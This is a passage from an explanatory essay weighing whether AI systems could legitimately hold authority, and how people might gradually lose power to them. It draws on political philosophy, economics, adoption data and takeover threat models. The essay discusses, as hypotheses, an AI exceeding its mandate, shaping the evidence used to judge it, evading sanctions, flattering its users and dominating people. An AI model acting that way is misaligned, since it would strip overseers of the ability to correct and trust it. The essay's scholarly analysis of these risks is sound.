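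The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, while MAI-DxO had a simulated panel of colleagues. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together, as they might be on a baffling case in a large hospital.

The simulation also limits what the result can show. When somebody asked for a test the original patient never had, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers for Nori and colleagues and found none that gave the diagnosis away. But a case file contains only what somebody thought worth recording, so a file on the sick Texas cows might well have left out the dead cats.

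Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus explained the patient's condition. Overall, the model scored 67 percent and physicians scored 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This 12-point lead is smaller than the 33-point lead on Microsoft's emergency cases, but the models and tasks differed too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of simulation.

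Neither result shows that patients would get better. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, makes the same point about most studies of this kind. Microsoft plans a hospital study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and physicians assess them independently.

Even so, the scores are high enough that a generalist with a baffling patient and no specialist nearby would need a good reason to ignore such a system. They don't settle whether it should make the final decision. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, which a biopsy or the course of the disease may reveal, but no test can determine how much hardship a farm family should bear before a lender forecloses.

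### Plato, Brennan and Raz

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has studied navigation. They dismiss the one person who understands it as a stargazer. Plato wanted future rulers to spend ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in lesser offices before they took power at fifty. They would own no property and have no private families, so they would have little to gain from ruling badly. An AI has no children to enrich either, but the company that trains it may have shareholders who could profit from its decisions.

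The philosopher Jason Brennan made the modern case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to jurors, who would wrong a defendant by ignoring the evidence even if the court had selected them fairly. Voters also hold power over people who never chose them. Since many voters know very little about politics, Brennan thinks a society may restrict or weight votes by competence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of this argument.

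Joseph Raz's account of authority suits an AI better, because it doesn't require people to understand the ruler's reasoning. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out alone. A farmer, for example, already has good reason to keep the herd healthy. If following the AI's instructions keeps more cows healthy than the farmer's own judgement would, the AI has a claim to be obeyed on how to care for them.

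Suppose the farmer is right about 60 percent of yes-or-no treatment decisions and the AI about 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 of every 100 decisions, and the AI will be right on 36 of those. A farmer who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will do no better than without it. This helps explain why Raz thought a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, whereas ordinary advice would only add to it.

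Such authority depends on the person and the matter being decided. The AI might have it over a farmer but not over an experienced vet. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, as many people would say of marriage. Rost adds that people must be able to assess the authority's record for themselves. A farmer can do this fairly easily for sick cows, but it would be much harder for a system that managed the whole economy, because nobody could observe how the economy would have done without it.

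### Knowledge and the right to rule

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl replied to defenders of guardianship that ruling well takes more than technical skill. Rulers must also know which ends are worth pursuing, and be virtuous enough to pursue them even against their own interests. Dahl thought that no identifiable group had shown it could meet these demands. Somebody would also have to choose the guardians, which takes some of the judgement that the public supposedly lacks.

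Hasday's discussion of robot umpires in baseball illustrates the difference between technical skill and knowing what to aim for. Human umpires get about 8 percent of ball-and-strike calls wrong, and even people who dislike the machines concede that they are more accurate. But under the rulebook, a pitch that only clips the edge of the three-dimensional strike zone is a strike, while umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. A machine can locate the pitch to within a fraction of an inch, but the league cannot settle by measurement whether to follow the rulebook or the custom.

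The best answer to Dahl is that his doubts were about human beings. In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), Growiec imagines a superintelligence that is intellectually more capable than any individual, company or society. Rost accepts that such a system might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have, and that the case against guardianship would then need another basis. The same answer might also work against the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that a varied group of people deliberating together outperforms even very able experts, since she compares people with other people.

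Dahl's demand for virtue is harder to answer. Developers can test a system's knowledge by setting it problems with known answers, but its good behaviour while people can still correct it is much weaker evidence of how it would behave once they could not.

The political philosopher David Estlund objects to guardianship even if the guardian knows best. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone who knows more therefore has the right to give orders. A surgeon may correctly judge that a patient needs an operation and still have no right to perform it without consent. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

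The best reply to Estlund comes from his own work. He describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey, but refusing would be wrong, so the attendant has authority anyway. A defender of AI rule could argue that an AI system would have authority on the same grounds if it alone could prevent a nuclear war. But the example supports only temporary authority, since the attendant's ends when the ambulances arrive, and such a system could keep its authority permanently.

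### The benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's objection, based on the ideal of non-domination, applies even to a ruler who never does wrong. A slave with a gentle master is still a slave, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and nobody would stop him. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. A superintelligence that its subjects could not effectively contest would dominate them, however well it looked after them.

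In November 2026, the writer Ruxandra Teslo described much the same condition, which she calls "Handover". EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her warning that people could be safe and supported but have little say in important public choices. By her account, an engineer who works on advanced models expects human authority to disappear after superintelligence arrives, and considers this preferable to extinction. Some people trust such a system to fix the failures of politics, and others see no practical way to resist it. Teslo replies that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the system would keep acting in their interests. A permanent handover would also bind later generations.

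A person can agree with the engineer that handover is better than extinction and still not support handover, because there may be futures in which people keep control.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a simpler idea of freedom as the absence of interference, give perhaps the best answer to Pettit. They argue that unchecked power reduces freedom only by making interference more likely. If a well-built ruler had a one-in-a-million chance of mistreating its subjects, they would lose almost no freedom, and far less than the North Dakota farmers lost to their county offices. Pettit replies that a slave could then become freer by flattering the master, since flattery makes a beating less likely. That seems wrong, because having to flatter a master looks like a symptom of slavery.

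The disagreement is about what freedom is, and better technology would not resolve it. The appeal to low risk also has a practical problem, which Teslo's warning illustrates. Somebody has to estimate the one-in-a-million chance, and people without oversight of the system cannot independently check the estimate.

### Faculties that grow only with use

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a perfect despot, a ruler of superhuman mental activity who managed all the affairs of a passive people. He expected their minds to weaken, because few people think hard about a question when their answer will make no difference. He had already argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. In that book he also imagined machines that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try legal cases, and he thought it would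 be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for them.

One answer is that people could use their minds on something else. They still run marathons although cars are faster, and someone freed from a dull office job might exercise more judgement in leading a choir. Mill would probably have thought a choir was not enough, because he valued jury service and parish office for making ordinary people weigh interests other than their own in decisions that affected strangers.

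Mill also wanted educated people to have extra votes, so he was not arguing for equal power. His objection would allow an AI to make many decisions, as long as everyone kept a real share in some important ones. The objection is partly a factual claim about deskilling, which evidence could confirm or refute.

### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a more modest proposal than a superintelligent world ruler, in which the system would have one constitutionally limited job, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Governments would keep all their other powers and could suspend or replace the system, which would need their reauthorisation at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The proposal has to meet six conditions, most of which people already expect of bodies such as central banks.

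| Condition | What goes wrong | What it would take to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for its decisions | New theory |
| Non-domination | People cannot effectively contest a system so much more capable than they are | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: deciding at the lowest level that can cope | It does nearly everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better design, such as limits that an independent body enforces |
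| Institutional resilience | Everything depends on one system | Better design, such as several systems that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its work, and it may evade sanctions | Mainly technical progress |
| Corrigibility: accepting correction and shutdown | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Mainly technical progress |

Rost classes the first four failures as structural, meaning they come from the gap in ability and would persist however engineers built the system. The growth of the system's remit is perhaps the easiest to picture, because nobody would need to break the law. Legislatures might give the system more work because it had done the first job well. It might exceed its mandate in a pandemic with good results, and the public would probably forgive it. Since most problems affect other problems, there would also usually be a reasonable case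 for letting it coordinate one more.

Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair because theories of both assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls held that governments should justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can assess, which presupposes that citizens can understand those reasons. Pettit's idea of control likewise presupposes that people can tell when a decision is arbitrary. Rost argues that neither theory explains what justification or control would mean if people could not understand the reasons or recognize arbitrary decisions.

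The same gap explains why the checks fail together. One check can make up for a weakness in another. A central bank that keeps its reasoning secret may still have to answer to legislators, for example, and politicians can replace its governor if they dislike the answers. But legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people who can evaluate the institution independently. If three checks each miss a bad decision one time in five and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only once in 125 times. If they all fail because nobody understands the decision, they will all miss it one time in five, which is no better than one check alone.

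Much depends on whether people really could not understand the system's reasoning. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might let people read, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with every step laid out. If the reasoning were merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem. People can also often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Few vets would have suspected bird flu in cattle, but a laboratory confirmed it once somebody sent samples. Such checks would help much less if the system could influence the evidence, and Rost points out that a superintelligence might be able to anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it.

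### Central banks and courts

The arguments that expertise gives nobody the right to rule and that unchecked power is domination might seem too broad, because they could also be reasons to object to central bankers and judges. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, and voters do not elect the judges of many high courts.

Some of these institutions meet Rost's conditions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, because inflation figures are public, legislators have economists to help them question the governor, and politicians control appointments. Most citizens don't need to understand monetary policy as long as enough outsiders do and can speak publicly about it. Similarly, a patient reader can follow even a 200-page court judgment, and other judges can usually hear an appeal.

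Some existing institutions do worse. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a European Commission proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it but cited a lack of support among governments, and the rules would have allowed it to proceed. Rost also discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits and its score did not determine the sentence. The developer kept the program's workings secret. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers did, so a judge could sensibly disagree with its score.

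A defender of guardianship might still object that Rost takes the conditions from democratic theory and then finds that an undemocratic ruler fails them. Rost answers that the conditions produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions, so failure isn't automatic. This is a fair answer, but it gives someone who judges rulers purely by results no reason to accept the conditions. Rost's better reply is that even this person needs an independent way to find out what the results are.

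The objections therefore leave room for AI to have some authority. A system that set insulin doses would resemble a central bank more than one of Plato's guardians if its results were published, outsiders tested it and doctors could switch it off. Rost suggests confining such authority to fields where people can judge the outcomes.

### What people accept and what is legitimate

Some lawyers argue that people would feel cheated by a machine judge, because having a day in court means having a person hear the case. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In two experiments, members of the public rated the fairness of proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They generally thought the human proceedings were fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances, they thought the AI's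 proceedings were no less fair than a human's.

The gap seemed to come more from a belief that human judges would be accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether the machine would let people have their say. If so, acceptance could rise quickly once people believed that machines were more accurate. Yalcin and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, found a preference for human judges that might last longer. Their participants recognised that algorithmic judges would be cheaper and faster but trusted them less than human judges, especially in emotionally complicated cases. Participants in both sets of experiments judged imagined proceedings with nothing at stake for themselves, and the work predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

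Baseball offers a real-world test with lower stakes than a court. Everybody agrees that the robot umpire is more accurate, but people still disagree about whether it should make the calls. Some critics would rather live with missed calls, as the game has for 150 years. Hasday reports that the minor leagues tried one version in which the machine called every pitch and another in which a human umpire made the calls and teams could appeal a limited number to the machine. By early 2025, the major leagues were aiming to introduce the appeal version.

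This is evidence about what people accept, which matters because people are more likely to obey courts they think are fair. It does not establish that a machine would have the right to decide, since people have accepted rulers who had no right to rule and resented courts that were legitimate. A superintelligence might also be persuasive enough to win high ratings whatever it decided, in which case the ratings would mainly measure its persuasiveness. The engineer in Teslo's account accepts handover because he thinks the alternative is extinction, which is a poor basis for consent. People's ability to change their minds later and take the decisions back would be better evidence of legitimacy than the number who agreed at the start.

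## The view that people will keep most roles

Sceptics expect people to keep most roles, while both those who fear losing their influence and those who would welcome a wiser ruler tend to assume that AI will take over most of them. The sceptics argue that human work will stay worth paying for, that institutions change slowly, that customers often want to deal with a person, and that people will resist losing their livelihoods. Some of these arguments are about pay and others about power, and a person can keep one without the other.

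### Briefs and crates

The economic argument starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The same reasoning applies to a person working beside a better machine.

In an invented example, an AI system can write 10 legal briefs or pack 10 crates in an hour, while a person can write 1 brief or pack 5 crates. A firm has one AI system and one worker, and needs 5 crates packed within the hour. If the AI packs them, it has half an hour left to write 5 briefs, and the person writes 1, for a total of 6. If the person packs them, the AI can write for the whole hour and the firm gets 10 briefs. The person should therefore pack, even though the AI packs twice as fast, because the firm loses a whole brief for each crate the AI packs and only a fifth of a brief for each crate the person packs.

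The person has a job, but the pay depends on what another copy of the AI would cost. Suppose the firm can rent a copy for $1 an hour, and it packs 10 crates an hour, at 10 cents each. A person who packs 5 an hour saves the firm 50 cents, so the firm has no reason to pay more than that, or $20 for a forty-hour week. Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, but rents and food prices depend partly on land, which AI would not make more plentiful.

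The answer would be very different if the firm couldn't get another copy of the AI at any price. Suppose each brief sells for $20. Packing 5 crates would take the AI half an hour, in which it could have written $100 worth of briefs, so the firm could afford to pay the person almost $100 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that both can gain by dividing the work, but whether the person can live on what they earn depends on how scarce and expensive AI remains.

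### Why people might not go the way of horses

Horses lost nearly all their work to engines, and their numbers collapsed. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that the same is unlikely to happen to people. Engines were roughly 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, so horses had no task in which they could usefully specialise. AI's advantage over people may vary between jobs. If an AI could replace a thousand software engineers but only two economists, people could still usefully specialise in economics.

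In economists' terms, AI would then be an imperfect substitute for human labour. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every task. Even graduates are not perfect substitutes for workers without degrees. The elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers measures how readily employers can swap one group for the other. It is just under 2, whereas for perfect substitutes it would be infinite.

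Tabarrok accepts that this does not guarantee good wages, because the things people make could become cheap faster than people learn to make more of them. In the crate example, the AI can do the work of ten people at writing briefs and two at packing, so it is an imperfect substitute, but the person earns no more than 50 cents.

His case therefore depends more on two further claims. One is that new technology will make people more productive. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still make a living because a tractor lets each of them grow much more. Horses couldn't benefit in the same way because they can't drive tractors. The other is that people will own the AI systems and spend much of the new income on things that other people provide. For example, Google has saved office workers a great deal of time, and they spend the gains on restaurants and health care.

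Two of Tabarrok's critics, Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz, agree that human labour would keep some value but think it could be worth less than a worker needs to survive. In Barnett's simplest model, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so adding billions of AI agents has the same effect as adding a huge number of workers. Wages fall until firms have built enough factories and equipment for everyone to use, which might take a long time. Even then, wages might stay lower if the good factory sites run out. Barnett accepts that faster innovation could more than make up for the loss.

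Tabarrok says he would be wrong if robots with human-like intelligence were cheap enough to take many jobs but too expensive to make the economy much richer. He would also be wrong if people lived mostly in virtual worlds and spent their money on status goods that only AI can make. He considers both unlikely.

The tractor may be a less reassuring example than he suggests. It raised farmers' productivity because it needed a driver. If an AI system can drive the tractor, choose the seed and sell the crop, a farmer who owns the land can still collect the profit, but a hired hand has little left to offer.

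### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI research, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which takes people and organisations time. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

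AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. These results are much better evidence of what AI can do than of how soon a county court will use it, because producing a proof doesn't require a licence, a new building or retrained staff.

A single slow step can also limit how much AI speeds up a whole process. Suppose an officer spends ten hours on each farm loan, eight on paperwork and two visiting the farm. If AI did the paperwork instantly, each loan would still take two hours, so the officer could handle at most five times as many. The role would remain because officers would still visit farms, but unless farmers took out more loans, the lender would need only a fifth as many officers.

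Software companies face fewer such obstacles than lenders do, and Google DeepMind is better placed than almost anyone to use AI. Yet sceptics can reasonably cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI developers need people this often, an ordinary bank probably will too for some time.

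However, the figure counts every change that involved a person, regardless of how much the person did. Correcting one line would count the same as writing the whole change. If each programmer supervised ten times as many changes as before, the figure could stay at 88 percent while the company needed far fewer programmers. The figure also describes the systems of 2026. More capable systems might need much less steering, and a single measurement doesn't show how quickly that need is shrinking.

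### Call centres

Call centres ought to be among the first workplaces to lose people to AI, since the work is almost entirely conversation and looking things up. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that worldwide employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the last eight showed lower employment than a year earlier.

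The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible cause, but there may be others. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

In the Philippines, by contrast, one of the main destinations for this work, call-centre jobs nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives a similar figure, 1.9 million, for the country's whole outsourcing industry, which includes workers who don't take customer calls. The industry's association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, roughly 3 percent of that total.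 Entry-level work is the weak point, which fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would stop hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone.

The global and Philippine figures are compatible, because companies that move work from expensive countries to cheaper ones can add jobs in the Philippines while the worldwide total falls. Together they support the sceptics' doubts about how quickly AI will replace workers. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, one of the occupations most exposed to AI had shrunk by about a twentieth. But if companies kept people because chatbots mishandled difficult calls, that reason would disappear once the chatbots got better. The figures are therefore a much better guide to the next few years than to what would happen under a superintelligence.

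### Wanting a person

For some work, customers want a human even if a machine does the job better. People still watch human chess players, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Tabarrok expects similar tastes, along with people's bias towards other humans and their wish for status, to sustain a market for handmade luxuries.

Even modest spending of this kind could support a lot of workers. Suppose AI made the American economy ten times larger, and people spent only 5 percent of their income on services from other people. That spending would equal half of today's output. Since workers now receive around 60 percent of output, they would together earn about five-sixths of what they earn today. If the economy grew more than twelvefold, they would earn more than today. But their share of the economy would fall from 60 percent to 5 percent. Wages could therefore hold up, as the sceptics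 expect, even if people lost influence, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

The preference for a person also has limits. Shoppers once chatted with cashiers, but many now use self-checkouts because they care more about getting home quickly. A patient might accept a slightly less accurate doctor in return for human company. That choice would be harder to justify if the AI were as far ahead of doctors as MAI-DxO was in Microsoft's simulated cases. The patient could also have both if the AI made the diagnosis and a nurse explained it.

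This last arrangement would keep the nurse employed, but the AI would make the decision. Much of the work that customers want people to do, such as performing, serving food or keeping somebody company, involves few decisions that bind others. A society could have many human musicians and waiters but no human loan officers. Judges are an exception, since many people want a human judge because of what the judge decides.

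### Resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback between the economy, politics and culture in which each loss makes the next more likely, but they omit feedback in which a loss provokes opposition that slows or reverses the process.

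A calculation with invented numbers shows how much growing opposition could matter. If machines took over a tenth of the remaining human decisions every year, people would make 35 percent of today's decisions after ten years and about 4 percent after thirty. If growing opposition cut the rate of takeover by a fifth each year, from 10 percent to 8, then 6.4 and so on, people would still make 63 percent after ten years, and the share would level off at about 60 percent.

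People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

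Jedlička expects people to split over AI. Those whose income depends on the industry would defend it, and some people attached to AI companions might join them. Workers who had lost jobs or autonomy would form an opposing bloc. He thinks AI systems that supervise or prescribe behaviour could also provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat. Countries would also diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a longer tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while China's government can control both AI companies and public debate. It would therefore be surprising if people lost influence uniformly across the world.

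People could resist superintelligence before it exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted to prevent it.

All this makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual forecasts for a long time before unrest broke out. Nor, he says, does the fact that societies have corrected themselves in the past guarantee that they could do so against a cognitively superior AI, which might even foresee unrest and steer it.

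Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. If people also lost the power to strike as machines replaced them, opposition might grow angrier but less effective, and the rate of takeover in the calculation above would not fall.

Recent attempts to protect call-centre jobs by law have achieved little. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes two American bills from mid-2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act and the HIRE Act. They would require employers to notify the government before moving call-centre work abroad. The government would list the companies that do so and cut them off from federal grants and contracts. Both bills were still in committee a year later. Their penalties are also aimed at foreign labour, so a company could avoid them by replacing its American staff with software.

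Outsourcing can hide job losses that might provoke resistance. After introducing AI, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back its work with an offshore contractor. HCAMag reports that this cut hundreds of jobs without a formal layoff process at the bank.

### Dealing with problems as they appear

If people lose influence slowly, they may have time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, uses this argument to suggest leaving much of the work on the problem until later. A coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late, and whoever was behind it would resist attempts to stop it. A gradual process would be easier to understand once it was under way. People could use powerful AI to help deal with it, and they would all have a reason to act if they were all losing out.

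The post assumes that AI will do almost all the work and make almost all the decisions, so it does not expect people to keep their jobs. It argues that this could be very good if the AI were aligned, and is sceptical that people would lose control as a result. Wages would vanish, but people would own the machines, as Wiblin also pointed out to Duvenaud, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Heads of government and company bosses would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Since only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, they could probably agree on how to prevent such a loss of power.

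On this reasoning, the danger comes either from misaligned AI or from a small group that ends up with all the power. The post's guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either of these. A farmer would probably be outside the small group, and so could still lose power to it.

A reply posted underneath, in defence of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether people who own assets or hold office would still have control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown from around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over how the money was spent. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he now has very little say over the money. AI systems might likewise earn money for people who could no longer direct them. Owners would also depend on the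 state to enforce their property rights, and anyone who lost their savings would be in much deeper trouble if they couldn't go back to work.

The same reply argues that money does not protect people from cultural influence. Anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. The post's author answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control what those systems promote.

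Another commenter disputes Duvenaud's use of figurehead kings as a model for future owners of AI. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later English monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. The commenter thinks this looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than like drift. This history weakens Duvenaud's model, but it supports the idea that people with titles and wealth can lose control.

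The post's author also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, companies sell AI that flatters its users because customers dislike hearing that they are losing control. People treat warnings as attacks on their status, and rival countries cannot verify each other's AI well enough to make a deal. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely.

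That scenario shows that the argument for waiting depends on people noticing the problem, agreeing that it is one, and still having enough power to fix it. Slow change helps them notice the problem but can leave them less able to fix it, since each year of delay may reduce their influence. Climate change was also slow, and Jedlička mentions it as a risk that people understood only after the technology was entrenched.

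### What a takeover would require

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines a different step in the argument by asking whether people would have to lose power if AI systems became very powerful and sought power for themselves.

He distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do many things without taking any from the patients, while illegitimate power over somebody always disempowers that person. The usual reason to expect AI to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to seek "power to", and showing that people would end up powerless requires a further argument.

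One such argument is that AI systems would have reason to exploit human labour or stop people from interfering. Bales replies that this holds only for systems within a certain range of ability. A weak system could not dominate people, while a strong enough one would have little use for their labour, and they would pose little threat to it. Even within that range, force would have to benefit the system more than trade, and people would fight back if attacked, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

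A second argument, which doesn't require such a range, is that an AI system could ruin people by taking the resources they live on, without controlling anybody. Bales thinks the risk depends largely on how ambitious the system's goals are. A system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very little, while one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever, might always seek more land and energy.

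Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals of this unlimited kind, but that the arguments for expecting both are speculative. He concedes that sufficiently powerful systems would probably be able to dominate people, which is a loss of freedom in Pettit's sense even if they never do so. He sets aside the dangers that some people will use AI to seize power over the rest and that AI will make the world too complicated for anyone to steer.

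His point about trade also depends on what people have to offer. Trade discourages war because both sides lose when it stops. If a person's labour is worth only 50 cents an hour, as in the crate example, an AI system would lose very little by ending the trade.

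## Would one system decide, or many?

Bales suggests that people under attack from one AI system might get help from other systems. This assumes that other systems would exist and be different enough to help. Similarly, a farmer whom one lender wrongly refuses needs a second lender that decides independently.

The claim that one AI would end up deciding everything can mean that one company supplies everybody's AI, that one model runs inside many companies' products, or that one system has the final say. Only the third could amount to a singleton.

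### One supplier, one model, one authority

One company, Pymetrics, screened job applicants for many employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used its software between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics then scored them with one of 555 models trained on how employers' existing staff played.

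Forty-two of those models served more than one company, so a person who scored badly at one got the same score at the others. Employers kept formal authority over hiring and could interview whomever they liked. But with about 2,400 applications for each position, managers were unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended, which gave pymetrics much of the effective influence over who got an interview. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An employer that lost control of its shortlists could still cancel the contract.

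A single authority could also use many models from different suppliers. A ministry, for example, might buy dozens of models from rival companies, combine their answers, and allow no appeal against the result.

### Who sells AI to businesses

According to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), three companies held 88 percent of business use of language models. The website Aigazine gives the shares as 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google, with Meta at 8. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. Menlo's mid-2025 figures came from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers. They covered larger American companies and successful start-ups and left out consumer products, according to Heise's *Changing of the guard*.

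Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and got a very different ranking. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that OpenAI received 56 percent of their spending on models. For 2026, the officers expected OpenAI to have 53 percent and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, a total of 89 percent. Both surveys give three companies nearly nine-tenths of this market, so the 88 percent is plausible for large businesses. Because the rankings differ, neither survey is a reliable guide to which company is ahead.

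More recent figures depend heavily on what one counts. In August 2026, 162 companies named the main platform on which they build AI agents, and 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Those three shares add up to only 68 percent. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that just two companies have 70 percent of the $34 billion market in AI for programming.

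Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Menlo Ventures' shares for 2025 give about 0.28, the same as a market split equally among three and a half companies. That is very concentrated, but the lead has not been secure. Menlo's figures show OpenAI falling from 50 percent of the business market at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that the company was regaining ground in August 2026.

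### What favours one system, and what works against it

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training cost $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers would have to recover $100 from each of them, while a company with a billion customers would need only $10. The leader could also use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead, as Cotra fears.

A shared system is also convenient. A farmer whose assistant already holds the accounts, herd records and letters from the bank will not want to start again with another. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that agents owned by the dominant internet companies would strengthen this lock-in, and propose agents that users control instead.

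Buyers might choose the same model even when they would do better as a group with different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a theoretical case in which two firms take turns hiring. Each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate public one. Each firm does better by choosing the public algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, they overlook the same good candidates, and their two hires can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own algorithm.

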